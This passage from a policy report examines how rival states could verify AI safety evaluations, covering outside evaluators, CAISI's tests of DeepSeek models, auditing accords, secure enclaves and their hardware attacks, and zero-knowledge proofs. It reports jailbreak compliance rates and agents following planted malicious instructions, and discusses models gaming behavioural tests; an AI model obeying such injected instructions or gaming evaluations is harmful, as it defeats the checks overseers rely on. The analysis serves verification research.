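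Deep access revealed something the public could not have known. In August, Anthropic publicly said that AI had sped up its research significantly, but not yet by a factor of two. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the private version put the central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Nobody had lied, but a rival reading only the public statement would have underestimated how close the company was to the threshold.

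Every evaluator who holds such material is also a new target for spies. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole a key to its account for public models in March 2026, and in May systematically probed its systems and tried to reach internal data. It believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but it called both incidents near-misses and spent more on security afterwards. A nonprofit would find it much harder to defend itself against a foreign intelligence service.

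### Testing a rival's models without asking

A state can test and retrain a rival's open-weight models on its own machines without permission. The developer never sees the test questions, and the tester gets access only to what the developer has already released.

CAISI did this with three models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, and published the results in September 2025. It ran the downloaded weights on its own servers and compared them with four American models on 19 benchmarks. The best American model beat the best DeepSeek model on almost all of them, with the widest margins in software engineering and cyber tasks. CAISI also tested a common jailbreak, a way of wording requests to get around a model's refusals. DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when the jailbreak was used, compared with 8% for the American reference models. When CAISI ran the models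 as agents and planted malicious instructions in their material, R1-0528 was 12 times as likely as the American models to follow them.

CAISI later tested Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, and judged it the most capable Chinese model at the time, though still behind the leading American ones. All these models date from 2025 and have since had successors.

The DeepSeek evaluation drew criticism, partly because of who ran it. CAISI belongs to the US Department of Commerce, whose secretary presented the findings as proof of American dominance. One test measured how often models repeated the Chinese Communist Party's narratives, which is reasonable to test for American buyers but has little to do with catastrophic risk. Eric Hartford, who develops open models, called the evaluation political and objected that it contained no evidence of backdoors or spying.

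The comparison of refusals is also technically weak because downloaded weights come without the filters that a company can add to a model it serves itself. Part of the gap between 94% and 8% may therefore reflect those filters rather than the models. Refusals also matter less for an open-weight model, since anyone with modest skill can train them away. The capability scores are more useful to a Verifier, and a Chinese laboratory could check them by running the same public benchmarks on the same weights.

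China does not have equivalent access to the strongest American models. It can download some American weights, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss, but the leading models are available only through interfaces, and OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their services in China. A Chinese tester could open an account through another country, but could test only the filtered product and might lose the account before finishing.

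This asymmetry would make identical rules look unequal in negotiations. If both states opened their most advanced models to inspection, American developers would give up more secrecy than Chinese developers that had already published their weights. Beijing could answer that it had been giving this information away for years for nothing in return. Both arguments leave out the models that developers have not released and what military customers have done with the published weights.

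### Auditors under the White House Accord

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that AI companies let outside evaluators work inside them. *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Calls for Pause in AI Development, Sort Of* (McKay, 2026) describes this as one of three steps in a wider call to slow development. The other two were common safety standards and American efforts to coordinate with other governments, including authoritarian ones. Amodei also ranked possible international agreements by difficulty. The second easiest was an agreement to test models for acute risks before release, which would require testers whose results the other governments believed.

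Anthropic put the domestic part into practice in October, when it announced "employee-like access" for a METR team. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six people received company equipment and workspace. SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture also evaluate Anthropic's work.

By then the idea had official backing. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a name the administration uses for all AI. The signatories were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI, which later accounts list as SpaceX. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out four layers of control:

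1. The company monitors its models' capabilities and behaviour during training and use.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and oversees the repairs.

The accord creates no new legal requirements. The companies have agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December 2026, but Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The auditors send their reports to the company's own board, and no foreign government receives them.

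The auditors may also lack settled standards to apply. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but wrote in a personal capacity, worries that people are talking about verifying and auditing before the science can support it. Companies do not yet make standard claims about risk that an outsider could clearly confirm or refute, and a model may score well on a behavioural test only because training taught it to do well on that test. Two honest auditors could therefore disagree about the same model, and a rival state could not tell whether their disagreement was honest or politically convenient.

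Even a competent domestic audit loses much of its force when it crosses a hostile border. Suppose, with invented numbers, that State B thinks there is a 50% chance that A's model is safe. An honest auditor would pass a safe model 95% of the time and an unsafe one 20% of the time. If B fully trusted the auditor, a pass would raise its confidence to

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.95}{0.5 \times 0.95 + 0.5 \times 0.20} \approx 83\%$$

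Now suppose B thinks there is an even chance that the auditor would pass any model its government wanted to pass. B would then expect a safe model to pass 97.5% of the time and an unsafe one 60% of the time, so a pass would raise B's confidence that the model is safe only to about 62%.

A failed audit is as informative as it would be if every auditor were honest. An auditor who passes everything on request never fails a model, so any failure must come from an honest auditor, and B can be about 94% confident that the model is unsafe. A's rivals should give most weight to evaluators' findings when they contradict the company, unless A has some reason to look dangerous. In May 2026, for instance, METR (2026) published its finding that an Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. Several years of such findings might persuade a rival that an evaluator is independent of the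 companies, but would not show whether it could resist an order from its government.

### Could both sides trust the same evaluator?

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes, the nearest thing to an international testing body, does not include China, one of the two main rivals. The network first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its ten founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. It is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. In February 2025 China launched its own counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association, which brings together existing universities, laboratories and research institutes.

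METR might not fill the gap. It works with the UK institute, belongs to a consortium run by an American government agency and advises the European AI Office. These connections help a Western evaluator, but Beijing would probably count them against METR.

Negotiators could choose among four broad designs.

| Design | What the evaluator learns | What people could leak | Who could apply pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
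| Each state's own institute, with exchanged reports | The home institute may see almost everything; the rival sees a report | Test methods, and hints about capabilities | The home government, which can dictate the text |
| Paired inspectors from both states | Whatever the host shows them, with both present | Training methods short enough to memorise | The host, through visas and delays; each inspector's own government |
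| Neutral host country | Test results, and much more if the weights go there | Anything local staff see, to either side's spies | Either rival, through trade, chips or security ties |
| International secretariat | Whatever its mandate allows | The same secrets, through more people from more countries | Members that control its budget and appointments |

Exchanging reports would be the easiest arrangement to start. Sheehan proposes that the two governments share approaches to testing for dangerous abilities, such as discovering new pathogens or evading human control. He accepts that American officials could not just take Chinese officials' word that they were testing for a risk, but he thinks a long conversation would show whether the other side had seriously thought about it. He also warns that testing for an ability can come close to building it. His rule of thumb is that Americans should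 want even an adversary to adopt a technique that makes a model 25% safer and 2% more capable.

The two institutes could make their reports more credible by first running the same tests on the same open-weight model. If their scores differed, they could compare procedures until they found the cause, without exposing secrets. The Joint Verification Experiment of 1988 played a similar role for nuclear tests. Agreement on a public model would show that both institutes were competent, but not that either would report honestly on a secret one.

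Paired inspectors would address the honesty problem more directly, because each side would have someone in the room, but those inspectors could memorize secrets. Nobody could memorize a model with a trillion weights, which fills a terabyte at one byte per weight, but a useful training method might fit on one page. At Votkinsk, American inspectors could do their job by measuring what came out of the plant's gates, whereas an AI evaluator who learns how a model works has seen the equivalent of the inside of the plant. The host could use managed access to hide everything except the agreed test, but then the visitors would have to trust the machine that displayed the answers.

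Having a neutral country run the tests would not remove that difficulty. If the weights stayed in the Prover's country and the neutral testers used them remotely, the Prover could connect the testers to a different model. If the weights were sent to the neutral country, it would have to protect one of the world's most valuable files from both rivals' intelligence services. Singapore and Switzerland are politically plausible hosts, but either would need experts and large numbers of advanced chips. The United States controls exports of those chips, so it could pressure the neutral evaluator.

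An international secretariat could develop lasting expertise and hire from both countries, as the chemical weapons inspectorate does for its field. But a larger staff means more people who could be recruited as spies. If each person with access had a 1% chance of passing secrets to an intelligence service in a given year, a team of ten would have about a 10% chance of at least one leak, and a staff of 50 would have about a 40% chance. Any host would have reason to take this risk seriously, since the CIA penetrated inspection teams in Iraq. The secretariat could divide its work so that few people saw all of it, but then fewer people would be able to notice that something was wrong.

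Exchanged reports seem feasible now, because each institute can begin with models it already tests and neither side has to let anyone in. They would be weak evidence on any claim that the two governments seriously dispute. For those claims, paired inspectors look the most promising of the four options, provided that they only watch an agreed test being run on an agreed file and take away nothing but the score. Before they could trust the computer that produced the score, the inspectors would need results from verification research that both countries trust. Shih and colleagues also discuss how the two countries could advance that research.

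## Running the test inside sealed hardware

To run B's test on A's model, a computer has to hold A's weights and B's questions at the same time. The administrator of an ordinary computer can read everything in its memory, so whichever state ran the machine would get the other's secret. Confidential computing aims to prevent this by running the test in an enclave, a sealed part of a processor whose contents the machine's owner should not be able to read or alter.

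Companies already use enclaves to reassure customers. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes how Meta uses AMD processors and Nvidia AI chips to summarise WhatsApp messages in a system designed so that even Meta cannot read them. Microsoft offers a service that runs language models in enclaves, and Anthropic has published its own design, according to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026).

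### Keys, measurements and signatures

The owner of a rented computer could read the customer's data, or run a different program from the one the customer asked for and send back false results. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) explains how an enclave counters each risk.

When an enclave starts, the processor creates a temporary key and encrypts everything the enclave keeps in memory, so the machine's owner would find only scrambled data there. The key stays in a part of the chip that no software can read, and the processor destroys it when the enclave stops.

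A digital signature exposes a substituted program. Anyone can check a signature with a public key, but only the holder of the matching private key can produce one. The maker burns secret numbers into each chip during manufacture, and the chip derives its private key from them. The maker also publishes a certificate confirming that the public key belongs to the chip. If the secret numbers leak, someone else can forge the chip's signature.

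As the enclave starts, each layer of its software hashes the next before handing over control, from the firmware through the operating system to the test program. This set of hashes is called a measurement, and changing one line of code changes it. The chip signs the measurement, and the signed report is called an attestation.

Before B sends its questions, it checks three things:

1. The signature leads back to the chip's maker through valid certificates.
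2. The report includes a random number that B has just chosen, so it cannot be an old report.
3. The measurement matches the program that both states agreed on.

The report also contains a public key that the enclave has just created. B uses this key to ensure that only the enclave can decrypt its questions. A makes the same checks before it sends the weights.

B builds the program from the published source code and hashes the result to learn which measurement to expect. This works only if the build is reproducible, meaning the same source code always produces exactly the same file. Otherwise B could tell that the enclave was running some fixed program, but not which one.

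*AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), an introduction to AMD's enclaves, warns that an attestation identifies the code the machine loaded but does not show that the code is correct. If the agreed program has a flaw that lets the weights leak, the attestation will still be valid. B also cannot rebuild the lowest layers of firmware, which Intel and AMD keep closed, so both states have to trust the chipmaker.

AI chips make verification harder. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026) notes that Nvidia's enclaves depend on an Intel or AMD enclave in the same machine, so B has to check two linked attestations. A large model also needs several AI chips, which exchange data constantly. Nvidia's Blackwell chips encrypt those links, according to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026). But *The Serialized Bridge* (2026) finds that attestation does not yet cover the program that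 manages the links or the tables that direct traffic between chips. There may be other gaps, since Nvidia's system is proprietary and, according to *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, difficult for researchers to inspect.

### Weights and questions in, one score out

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, designed a protocol for a developer and an auditor who do not trust each other. In the invented example, where A says that its model M answers fewer than 100 of B's 500 questions correctly, it would work like this:

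1. An enclave starts with a program that both states have inspected. It creates a fresh pair of keys and attests to the public one.
2. A checks the attestation, encrypts M's weights so that only the enclave can open them, and sends them in.
3. B does the same with its questions, answer key and marking program.
4. The enclave decrypts and hashes everything. It then runs the marking program on M in a sandbox, a closed-off area that prevents either side's code from interfering with the rest of the enclave.
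5. One number comes out, such as 90 correct answers.
6. The enclave signs a final attestation that binds the hashes of the model, the marking program and the questions to this number. The attestation goes into a public log.

A could also send the enclave the random number from its earlier commitment, so the enclave could confirm that M is the file A committed to. Because the final attestation covers all the hashes together, A cannot attach the score to another model, and B cannot later claim that it asked different questions.

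Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Amazon's Nitro enclaves, which had no AI chips. They tested Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight Meta model with 8 billion weights, on general knowledge, summarising and toxic conversations, using 500 prompts for each. Speed and cost are given per token, a short piece of text that is often part of a word.

| | Enclave on an ordinary processor | Same number of processor cores, no enclave | AI chip, no enclave |
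|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Cost of 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| General-knowledge questions answered correctly | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |

The enclave slowed the processor by only about 10%, but it more than doubled the cost because it needed a larger rented machine. Most of the penalty came from running a language model without an AI chip. The paper's headline figure is 21.7 times the cost of an AI chip, but that ratio matches the processor without the enclave. With the enclave, the same data give a ratio of about 48.

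If each of B's 500 questions needed a 200-token answer, the enclave would take about 15 hours and cost $5.80, which a state could easily afford. Memory was the more serious limit. To fit the model in the enclave, the researchers had to compress it by storing each weight in 4 bits instead of 16.

An enclave in the protocol can compress M and attest that the small file came from the large one, which prevents A from substituting a different model, but B's score still measures the compressed copy. In the prototype's results, the compressed model did about 13% worse on general knowledge than the version on the AI chip, partly because the two could take in different amounts of text. If M lost ability in the same proportion, a compressed copy that scored 18% would correspond to a full model at 20.6%, which is over the agreed limit. The states could set a lower limit for compressed copies, but testing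 M in the form A uses would be simpler.

AI chips with enclaves have since made that more practical. In *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights*, McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026) describe a test that Pour Demain, a Brussels think tank, ran on the enclave platform of McCann-Sayles and Verma's company, Tinfoil. The test used GLM-5.1, a Chinese model with about 744 billion weights, on eight Nvidia H200 chips. Enclave mode normally slows such a model by 5–7%, but the slowdown was 33–38% with tools attached that read the model's internal activity. This was mostly because the tools make the processor and the AI chips exchange many more messages, and the enclave has to encrypt each one. Even eight of these chips have only about 1.1 terabytes of memory in total, which is enough to store the model at one byte per weight but not two.

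### From stand-ins to a secret model

In 2024 OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops software for working with private data, tried the idea with staff from Anthropic and the UK's AI institute. Their joint paper, *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes the trial. Anthropic and the institute each kept their own file on their own servers and gave the other only a mock version with made-up contents. A researcher wrote the test using the mock files, and both organisations reviewed and approved the code. The real files were then sent over encrypted connections to an enclave in Microsoft's cloud, which ran on an AMD processor and an Nvidia H100 chip. The enclave sent the result to the researcher and shut down.

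Both files were public. Anthropic supplied GPT-2, an old OpenAI model, in place of its own models, and the institute supplied five rows of a biology dataset, CAMEL-bio, in place of its confidential tests. The process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds. The transfer and computation took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that, so most of the time went on reaching agreement, even with everyone on the same call.

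The pilot showed that two organisations could approve and run a shared computation in this way. But it used a single AI chip, nobody tried to break in, and the researcher could see the model's full architecture. OpenMined later wrote, in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, that the pilot had not reached the central milestone of two organisations protecting files that are really confidential.

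Google DeepMind announced that step on 27 August 2026. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes how outside evaluators tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of Google's smaller models, without seeing its weights, while Google could not see their prompts. The model ran on one H100 chip in Google's cloud. AVERI, a nonprofit that works on AI auditing, used prompts that no model had ever processed, covering weapons, cyberattacks and other hazards. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a second test with its own prompts on harmful content.

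*Double Blind Evals* reports several weaknesses in the set-up. Gemini depends on some of Google's own software, and the team judged that replacing it with open-source components would take too much engineering. The evaluators therefore could not inspect all the code, a limitation AVERI knew about and accepted. Outsiders also could not fully rebuild the enclave's operating system, because each build includes private signing keys. A Google service signed and verified the attestation, which made Google part of the checking process as well as the owner of the model and the server. Although a nonprofit might accept that arrangement from a company it works with, B would not accept it from A.

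### How both sides approve the code

The two sides can easily agree on a program if it contains no secrets. Trask and colleagues use the example of two millionaires who want to know which of them is richer without revealing their bank balances. Both millionaires can read a short public program that compares two numbers, check that the enclave is running it, and then send in their balances.

An AI test is harder because A's software for running M and B's marking program can be secret too. Trask and colleagues propose letting each side black out parts of its code if those parts use only functions from an approved list. The list includes basic operations, such as adding two tables of numbers, and excludes anything that could send data out. A tool checks that the hidden code keeps to the list. Both sides read the rest, and the enclave runs nothing until both have approved. The side that starts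 the enclave gets no special privilege except the power to switch it off.

The approved list helps stop secrets from leaking, but it would not stop A from cheating. A filter that recognises biology questions and spoils the answers also uses ordinary arithmetic, so A could hide one in the blacked-out code. B would then get an accurate score for the filtered model, but not for M without the filter. To rule this out, B would have to read enough of A's software to exclude a filter, or confirm that A's data centres always run M with the software used in the test.

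The measured code may also depend on unmeasured data. Trail of Bits concluded from WhatsApp's system that developers need to measure critical data and never trust anything unmeasured. In the example, a settings file could set M to give very short answers. If the enclave did not hash that file, the measurement would be the same with or without it.

According to Trask and colleagues, legal review and code review now limit these tests more than chip speed does. They hope that checking an attestation will one day be as simple as looking for the padlock in a web browser. Even then, two rival states would probably want to keep their code reviewers.

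### What still leaks

**Scores over repeated tests.** Suppose A may submit as many versions of M as it likes. It removes what M knows about one pathogen, and the score falls from 90 to 78. A can now guess that about a dozen of B's questions depend on that pathogen, and further runs would show it roughly what the whole test covers. B could similarly map what M knows by submitting one question at a time. The states can limit this by committing to their files in advance and agreeing on the number of runs. They can also have the enclave reveal only whether M passed, just as an information barrier for warheads shows only a green or red light.

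The test code's output can leak information about M. A score between 0 and 500 carries at most about nine bits, so leaking a one-terabyte weight file through scores alone would take about 900 billion tests. If the marking program could also return a one-gigabyte error log, a thousand tests would be enough. Even a single score could reveal a small secret, such as the number of layers in M, if a dishonest marking program returned that instead of the number of correct answers. *Two-Way Confidential VMs (2cVM)* (2026), a design for parties who distrust each other, restricts which output channels exist but does not inspect what passes through them, so A would have to read B's marking program closely.

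Limiting what leaves the enclave is harder when the Verifier studies M's internal activity, because it then needs to take away more than one number. Pour Demain's design adds controls that restrict and monitor this output, but somebody still has to decide which findings are harmless to release, and A and B would probably disagree.

**Timing.** B can estimate M's size from how long a test takes on a known set of chips. If A runs the server, it may be able to tell how long B's questions and M's answers are from the pauses between bursts of activity. The two sides could agree to release the result at a fixed time and pad the work with dummy questions. The 2024 pilot's report warns that large clusters create further leaks, because the timing of messages between chips can reveal how a model works. It lists this as a problem for research.

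**Size.** Encryption hides a file's contents but not its size. If A sends in 744 gigabytes and stores one byte per weight, M has roughly 744 billion weights. McCann-Sayles and Verma note that even the size of the weights or of the code that runs them can be highly sensitive. A could add random data to disguise the size, but the transfer would take longer and require more storage.

### Whoever holds the server

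All of these designs assume that whoever houses the server will not attack the chips. In the cloud, the same company usually owns the hardware and runs the software on it. *AMD SEV-SNP* explains that customers trust this company with the hardware but not with the software it runs. Three attacks published in late 2025 showed how cheaply such a company could abuse that trust.

Researchers at KU Leuven in Belgium and the University of Birmingham in England presented the first attack, Battering RAM. They used a device that cost less than 50 euros to extract sensitive information from protected servers, according to KU Leuven. The Hacker News (2025) reports that the attack could expose protected data on Intel machines and plant backdoors on AMD machines without raising suspicion. It could also undermine attestation. Intel, AMD and Arm, which designs processors for other companies, replied that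 their products were not designed to resist physical attacks.

A team from Georgia Tech and Purdue University broke Intel's older SGX enclaves with an attack called WireTap. The equipment for WireTap and another attack, Battering RAM, costs between $50 and $1,000, according to Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025). Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) notes that, on Intel machines, both attacks applied only to an older generation of server processors.

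Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) showed in *TEE.fail* that the problem extends to current servers, using equipment that cost less than $1,000 and that a hobbyist could buy second-hand. They extracted secret keys from inside an enclave on AMD's newest processors, and extracted a key that let them sign false attestations from a fully updated Intel server. They also passed off another computer's Nvidia attestation as their own, and ran AI work without protection while passing Nvidia's check. These attacks broke both of the enclave's guarantees, because an attacker could read the data and forge the evidence about which program had run.

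Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) adds that the attacker must control the server's operating system, but a server's owner already does. Intel replied that the research did not change its position on physical attacks. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that the company plans no countermeasures, for the same reason. Intel told the researchers that no software update can fix the weakness in its existing processors.

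Some attacks do not require opening the server. Shen and Qin, two researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, used software alone to forge valid attestations on the first AMD processors with this type of enclave (*Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, 2026). AMD responded that no action was necessary. Unmitigated Risk, a blog that keeps a chronology of enclave flaws, lists a 2024 attack that recovered a model's weights.

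In *TEE Anchor*, Sakurai (2026) judges that waiting for a robust hardware fix is not currently realistic, and proposes a stopgap in which an organisation signs a certificate for each processor it holds. A customer can then check that an attestation came from a guarded data centre and not from a machine in an attacker's possession. The check adds about five milliseconds, but it offers no protection if the attacker can get at the organisation's own machines. In a dispute between rivals, the certificate would assure B that the server was in A's building, where B does not want it because A could tamper with it.

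If the server is in A's building, A could read B's questions and train M to fail them. A could also skip the test and sign an attestation showing 90 correct answers. The certificates would look valid in both cases. An intelligence service can afford the $1,000 this takes, so an attestation from a server that A controls is little better evidence than A's own word. If the server is in B's building, B could try to steal the weights.

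Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on enclaves from different makers, so that each party can rely on the one it trusts. B might then insist that an American and a Chinese enclave give the same score. This would make it harder for A to forge the score but easier for A to steal B's questions, because both enclaves would hold them. If A had a 10% chance of defeating each enclave (an invented figure), independently of the other, it would have a 1% chance of defeating both and forging the score, but a 19% chance of defeating at least one and reading the questions.

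Companies face a milder version of the problem. In the Gemini tests, the evaluators mainly worried that their prompts would end up in Google's training data, perhaps by accident. An enclave guards against that well, because someone at Google would have had to tamper with the company's own servers to get the prompts, and risk a scandal for a better test score. Companies can also use enclaves to protect their own model weights and users' data, as in a design that Irregular, a security firm, worked on with Anthropic.

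A state hiding a dangerous model would have a stronger motive to tamper with an enclave than a company would, so companies will probably be able to rely on commercial enclaves before rival states can. For two rival states to rely on one, the server would have to be somewhere neither could access it alone, such as a jointly guarded data centre. Otherwise they would need evidence that is reliable no matter who owns the machine, which zero-knowledge proofs are meant to provide.

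## Mathematical proofs that a test was run

State A could run B's test on its own computers and send B the score with a zero-knowledge proof that the score is right. The proof is a file that B can check on any machine, with software B wrote itself, and owning the computers that ran the test doesn't help A forge it. *ZK-SR117* (Uddin, Orpita and colleagues, 2026), a study of proofs for bank regulators, describes a trade-off between proofs and enclaves. An enclave is faster and easier to set up, but the examiner has to trust the chip's maker. With a proof, the examiner relies on a mathematical assumption instead.

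### From weights to equations

In the invented example, A has declared that its model M answered 90 of B's 500 questions correctly. A would prove it like this:

1. A commits to M's weights by publishing the short code *c*. Only then does B hand over its questions and answer key, so A cannot retrain M to fail them.
2. Both sides agree on a set of equations that describe M's arithmetic and the marking.
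3. A runs M on the questions and keeps every intermediate number.
4. A commits to those numbers and generates a proof that they satisfy all the equations, that the weights are the ones behind *c*, and that the marks add up to 90.
5. B checks the proof against *c*, the questions, the equations and the score.

The equations are fairly simple, because a language model mostly multiplies and adds large tables of numbers. For functions that are hard to express as multiplication and addition, A proves that each pair of input and output appears in an agreed lookup table. Equations also check the marking. If *m* is the mark for one question, the equation *m*(*m* − 1) = 0 forces it to be 0 or 1, and another equation requires the 500 marks to add up to the declared score.

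Proof systems work with whole numbers and keep only the remainder after division by a large prime. AI models normally use fractions and round them as they go. A therefore has to convert M to whole numbers first, and the proof covers the converted version, which may answer a few questions differently from the original.

B can check the result with far less work than running M because random spot checks are very effective on this kind of arithmetic. Suppose M multiplies a table of inputs *X* by a table of weights *W* and A reports the result *Y*. Instead of repeating the multiplication, a checker can pick a random list of numbers *r* and test whether

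$$Y r = X (W r)$$

If *Y* is wrong anywhere, the two sides agree for at most one in *p* choices of *r*. If *p* is a 77-digit prime, a false result has less than one chance in 10⁷⁶ of passing. For tables with 4,096 rows and columns, the full calculation takes about 69 billion multiplications of individual numbers, and the check takes about 50 million.

B cannot do this check directly because it is not allowed to see *W*. In a zero-knowledge proof, A commits to the tables, receives random numbers called challenges, and returns a few combined values with evidence that they come from the committed tables. Extra random numbers mask these values so that they reveal nothing about the weights. A must not know the challenges before it commits, or it could tailor a false result to them. To avoid a live exchange, most systems derive the challenges from a hash of everything A has committed to, which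 also lets third countries check the same proof.

### What the proof guarantees

Let *x* be the public statement (the code *c*, the questions and the score) and *w* the secret data (the weights and the random number used in the commitment). The pair (*x*, *w*) belongs to the set *R* if *w* matches *c* and the weights produce that score on the questions. *P* is the Prover's procedure, *V* is the Verifier's, and an output of 1 means that the Verifier accepts.

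| Property | In plain words | Formal statement |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | If the claim is true and A follows the procedure, B accepts it. | If $(x,w)\in R$, then $\Pr[\langle P(w),V\rangle(x)=1]=1$ |
| Soundness | If the claim is false, B almost certainly rejects it, whatever A does. | If no $w$ gives $(x,w)\in R$, then $\Pr[\langle P^{*},V\rangle(x)=1]\le\varepsilon$ for every feasible $P^{*}$ |
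| Zero knowledge | B learns only that the claim is true, since B could have produced similar messages without A. | A simulator $S$ exists such that $S(x)$ is indistinguishable from what $V$ sees |

Soundness alone would give B almost no assurance here. A weight file is far longer than a 256-bit hash, so a huge number of other files share M's hash, even though nobody can find one. Most of those files are gibberish and would get every question wrong. The claim that some file behind *c* scores below 100 is therefore true however well M itself would score. B needs a stronger guarantee, called knowledge soundness, that A actually has such a file. Formally, there must be a procedure that could extract a valid *w* from any Prover that convinces *V*.

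B should also check whether a product labelled "zero-knowledge" meets that description. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) notes that the cryptocurrency industry often misapplies the term to proofs that are merely short. A short proof without the masking step could leak information about the weights.

### Proving times and the 500 questions

*Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) introduced a way to prove that a model with fixed, private weights reached a stated accuracy or fairness score on public inputs. A zkSNARK is a short zero-knowledge proof that needs no back-and-forth between the prover and the verifier.

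Proofs about small models already take little time. Uddin and colleagues tested a lending model on 32,768 real American mortgage records, divided into 32 batches. Proving how far approval rates differed between groups took under four seconds per batch, or about two minutes in total. Proving how well the model's predicted probabilities matched actual outcomes took about 14.7 seconds per batch. Two other designs failed. One overflowed beyond a few thousand records, and the other did not compile in a reasonable time. A placeholder code in the data also distorted the fairness figure, so a valid proof could have certified a meaningless number.

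Proofs are much harder to produce for large language models. In *zkLLM* (2024), Sun, Li and Zhang proved a complete run of a model with 13 billion weights in under 15 minutes, using one Nvidia A100 chip and a text of 2,048 tokens. The proof was smaller than 200 kilobytes.

If M were that size, A would need about one such proof per question. M writes its answer one token at a time, but A can afterwards feed the question and the finished answer through M in a single pass. That pass gives M's preferred next token at every position, and A proves that the answer always used it. The total is at most

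$$500 \times 15 \text{ minutes} = 7{,}500 \text{ minutes} = 125 \text{ hours}$$

on one chip, or 15 minutes on 500 chips. The proofs would take up less than 100 megabytes. At an invented price of $2 per chip-hour, the test would cost $250.

The proof would take roughly 500 times as much chip time as an enclave. In tests by Schnabl and colleagues, an AI chip produced 202 tokens per second from a model with 8 billion weights. At that speed, 500 answers of 200 tokens take a little over eight minutes. A 13-billion-weight model would need about 13 minutes if the time grew in proportion to its size, and about 14 if the enclave slowed it by 7%. The proof would probably take less chip time if A packed several short questions into each 2,048-token text.

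Frontier models are much larger. If proving time also grew in proportion to model size, a model with 744 billion weights, like the one Pour Demain tested, would need about 14 hours per question. The whole test would take 7,200 chip-hours and cost about $14,000. Many current models reason at length before they answer. At 20,000 tokens per question, the test would take about 70,000 chip-hours, or three days on 1,000 chips, and cost about $140,000. This estimate is probably too low, because part of a model's computation grows faster than the length of the text.

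A state could easily afford any of these sums for an occasional test. In April 2026, *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* judged proofs computationally prohibitive for models with tens of billions of weights, but it was about routine grant reviews, where the agency needs a new proof for every application. Two states might need only one test per major model. For them, the greater uncertainty is whether the method scales at all. Extrapolating from 13 billion weights to 744 billion can't settle this, because proving time and memory depend heavily on a model's design and the length of the text, and a model that doesn't fit on one chip would need a proof system that works across many.

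### What B still doesn't know

The equations reveal M's architecture (the number of layers, the size of each table and the order of the operations), which American developers often keep secret. A could add dummy layers or prove the run inside a general-purpose program that hides the structure, but either would make the proof take more computation.

A also sees B's questions, because it runs the test and builds the proof. A can't retrain M for this test, but it can use the questions to prepare its next model, so B would have to write new ones each time. B could expose fewer questions by committing to a large pool and revealing only a random sample after A has committed to M. Uddin and colleagues use a published number to choose their mortgage records, which makes it harder for a bank to pick only flattering ones. Rivals should both contribute to that number so that neither can steer the choice.

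B also needs a rule for failed attempts. Otherwise A could look at the questions, decide that M would score too high, and blame a broken machine for the missing proof. The simplest rule is that A fails the test if it doesn't submit a proof by an agreed date.

Proofs have one advantage over the enclave tests, in which A could hide a filter in code that B was not allowed to read. The equations are public, so B can see every step between the question and its mark, and A cannot hide a separate filter there. A could still have trained M itself to answer badly, and the proof does not show that the service in A's data centres uses the committed weights.

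### Hiding the model and the questions together

Secure multi-party computation lets A and B run the test together without either seeing the other's file. Each side splits its secret numbers into random-looking shares and gives one share of each number to the other side. Suppose M contains the weight 7, B's question contains the number 5, and all arithmetic uses remainders after division by 97. A splits 7 into 60 and 44, which add up to 104 and leave a remainder of 7. It keeps 60 and gives 44 to B. B splits 5 into 81 and 21, keeps 21 and gives 81 to A. A's computer adds 60 and 81 to get 141, which leaves a remainder of 44. B's computer adds 44 and 21 to get 65. The two results add up to 109, which leaves a remainder of 12, the sum of 7 and 5. Neither computer has both shares of the other side's number.

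Multiplication requires preparation. The two computers start with shares of two random numbers, *a* and *b*, and of their product *ab*. To multiply a weight *w* by an input *x*, they reveal only the differences *d* = *w* − *a* and *e* = *x* − *b*, and then compute

$$wx = ab + db + ea + de$$

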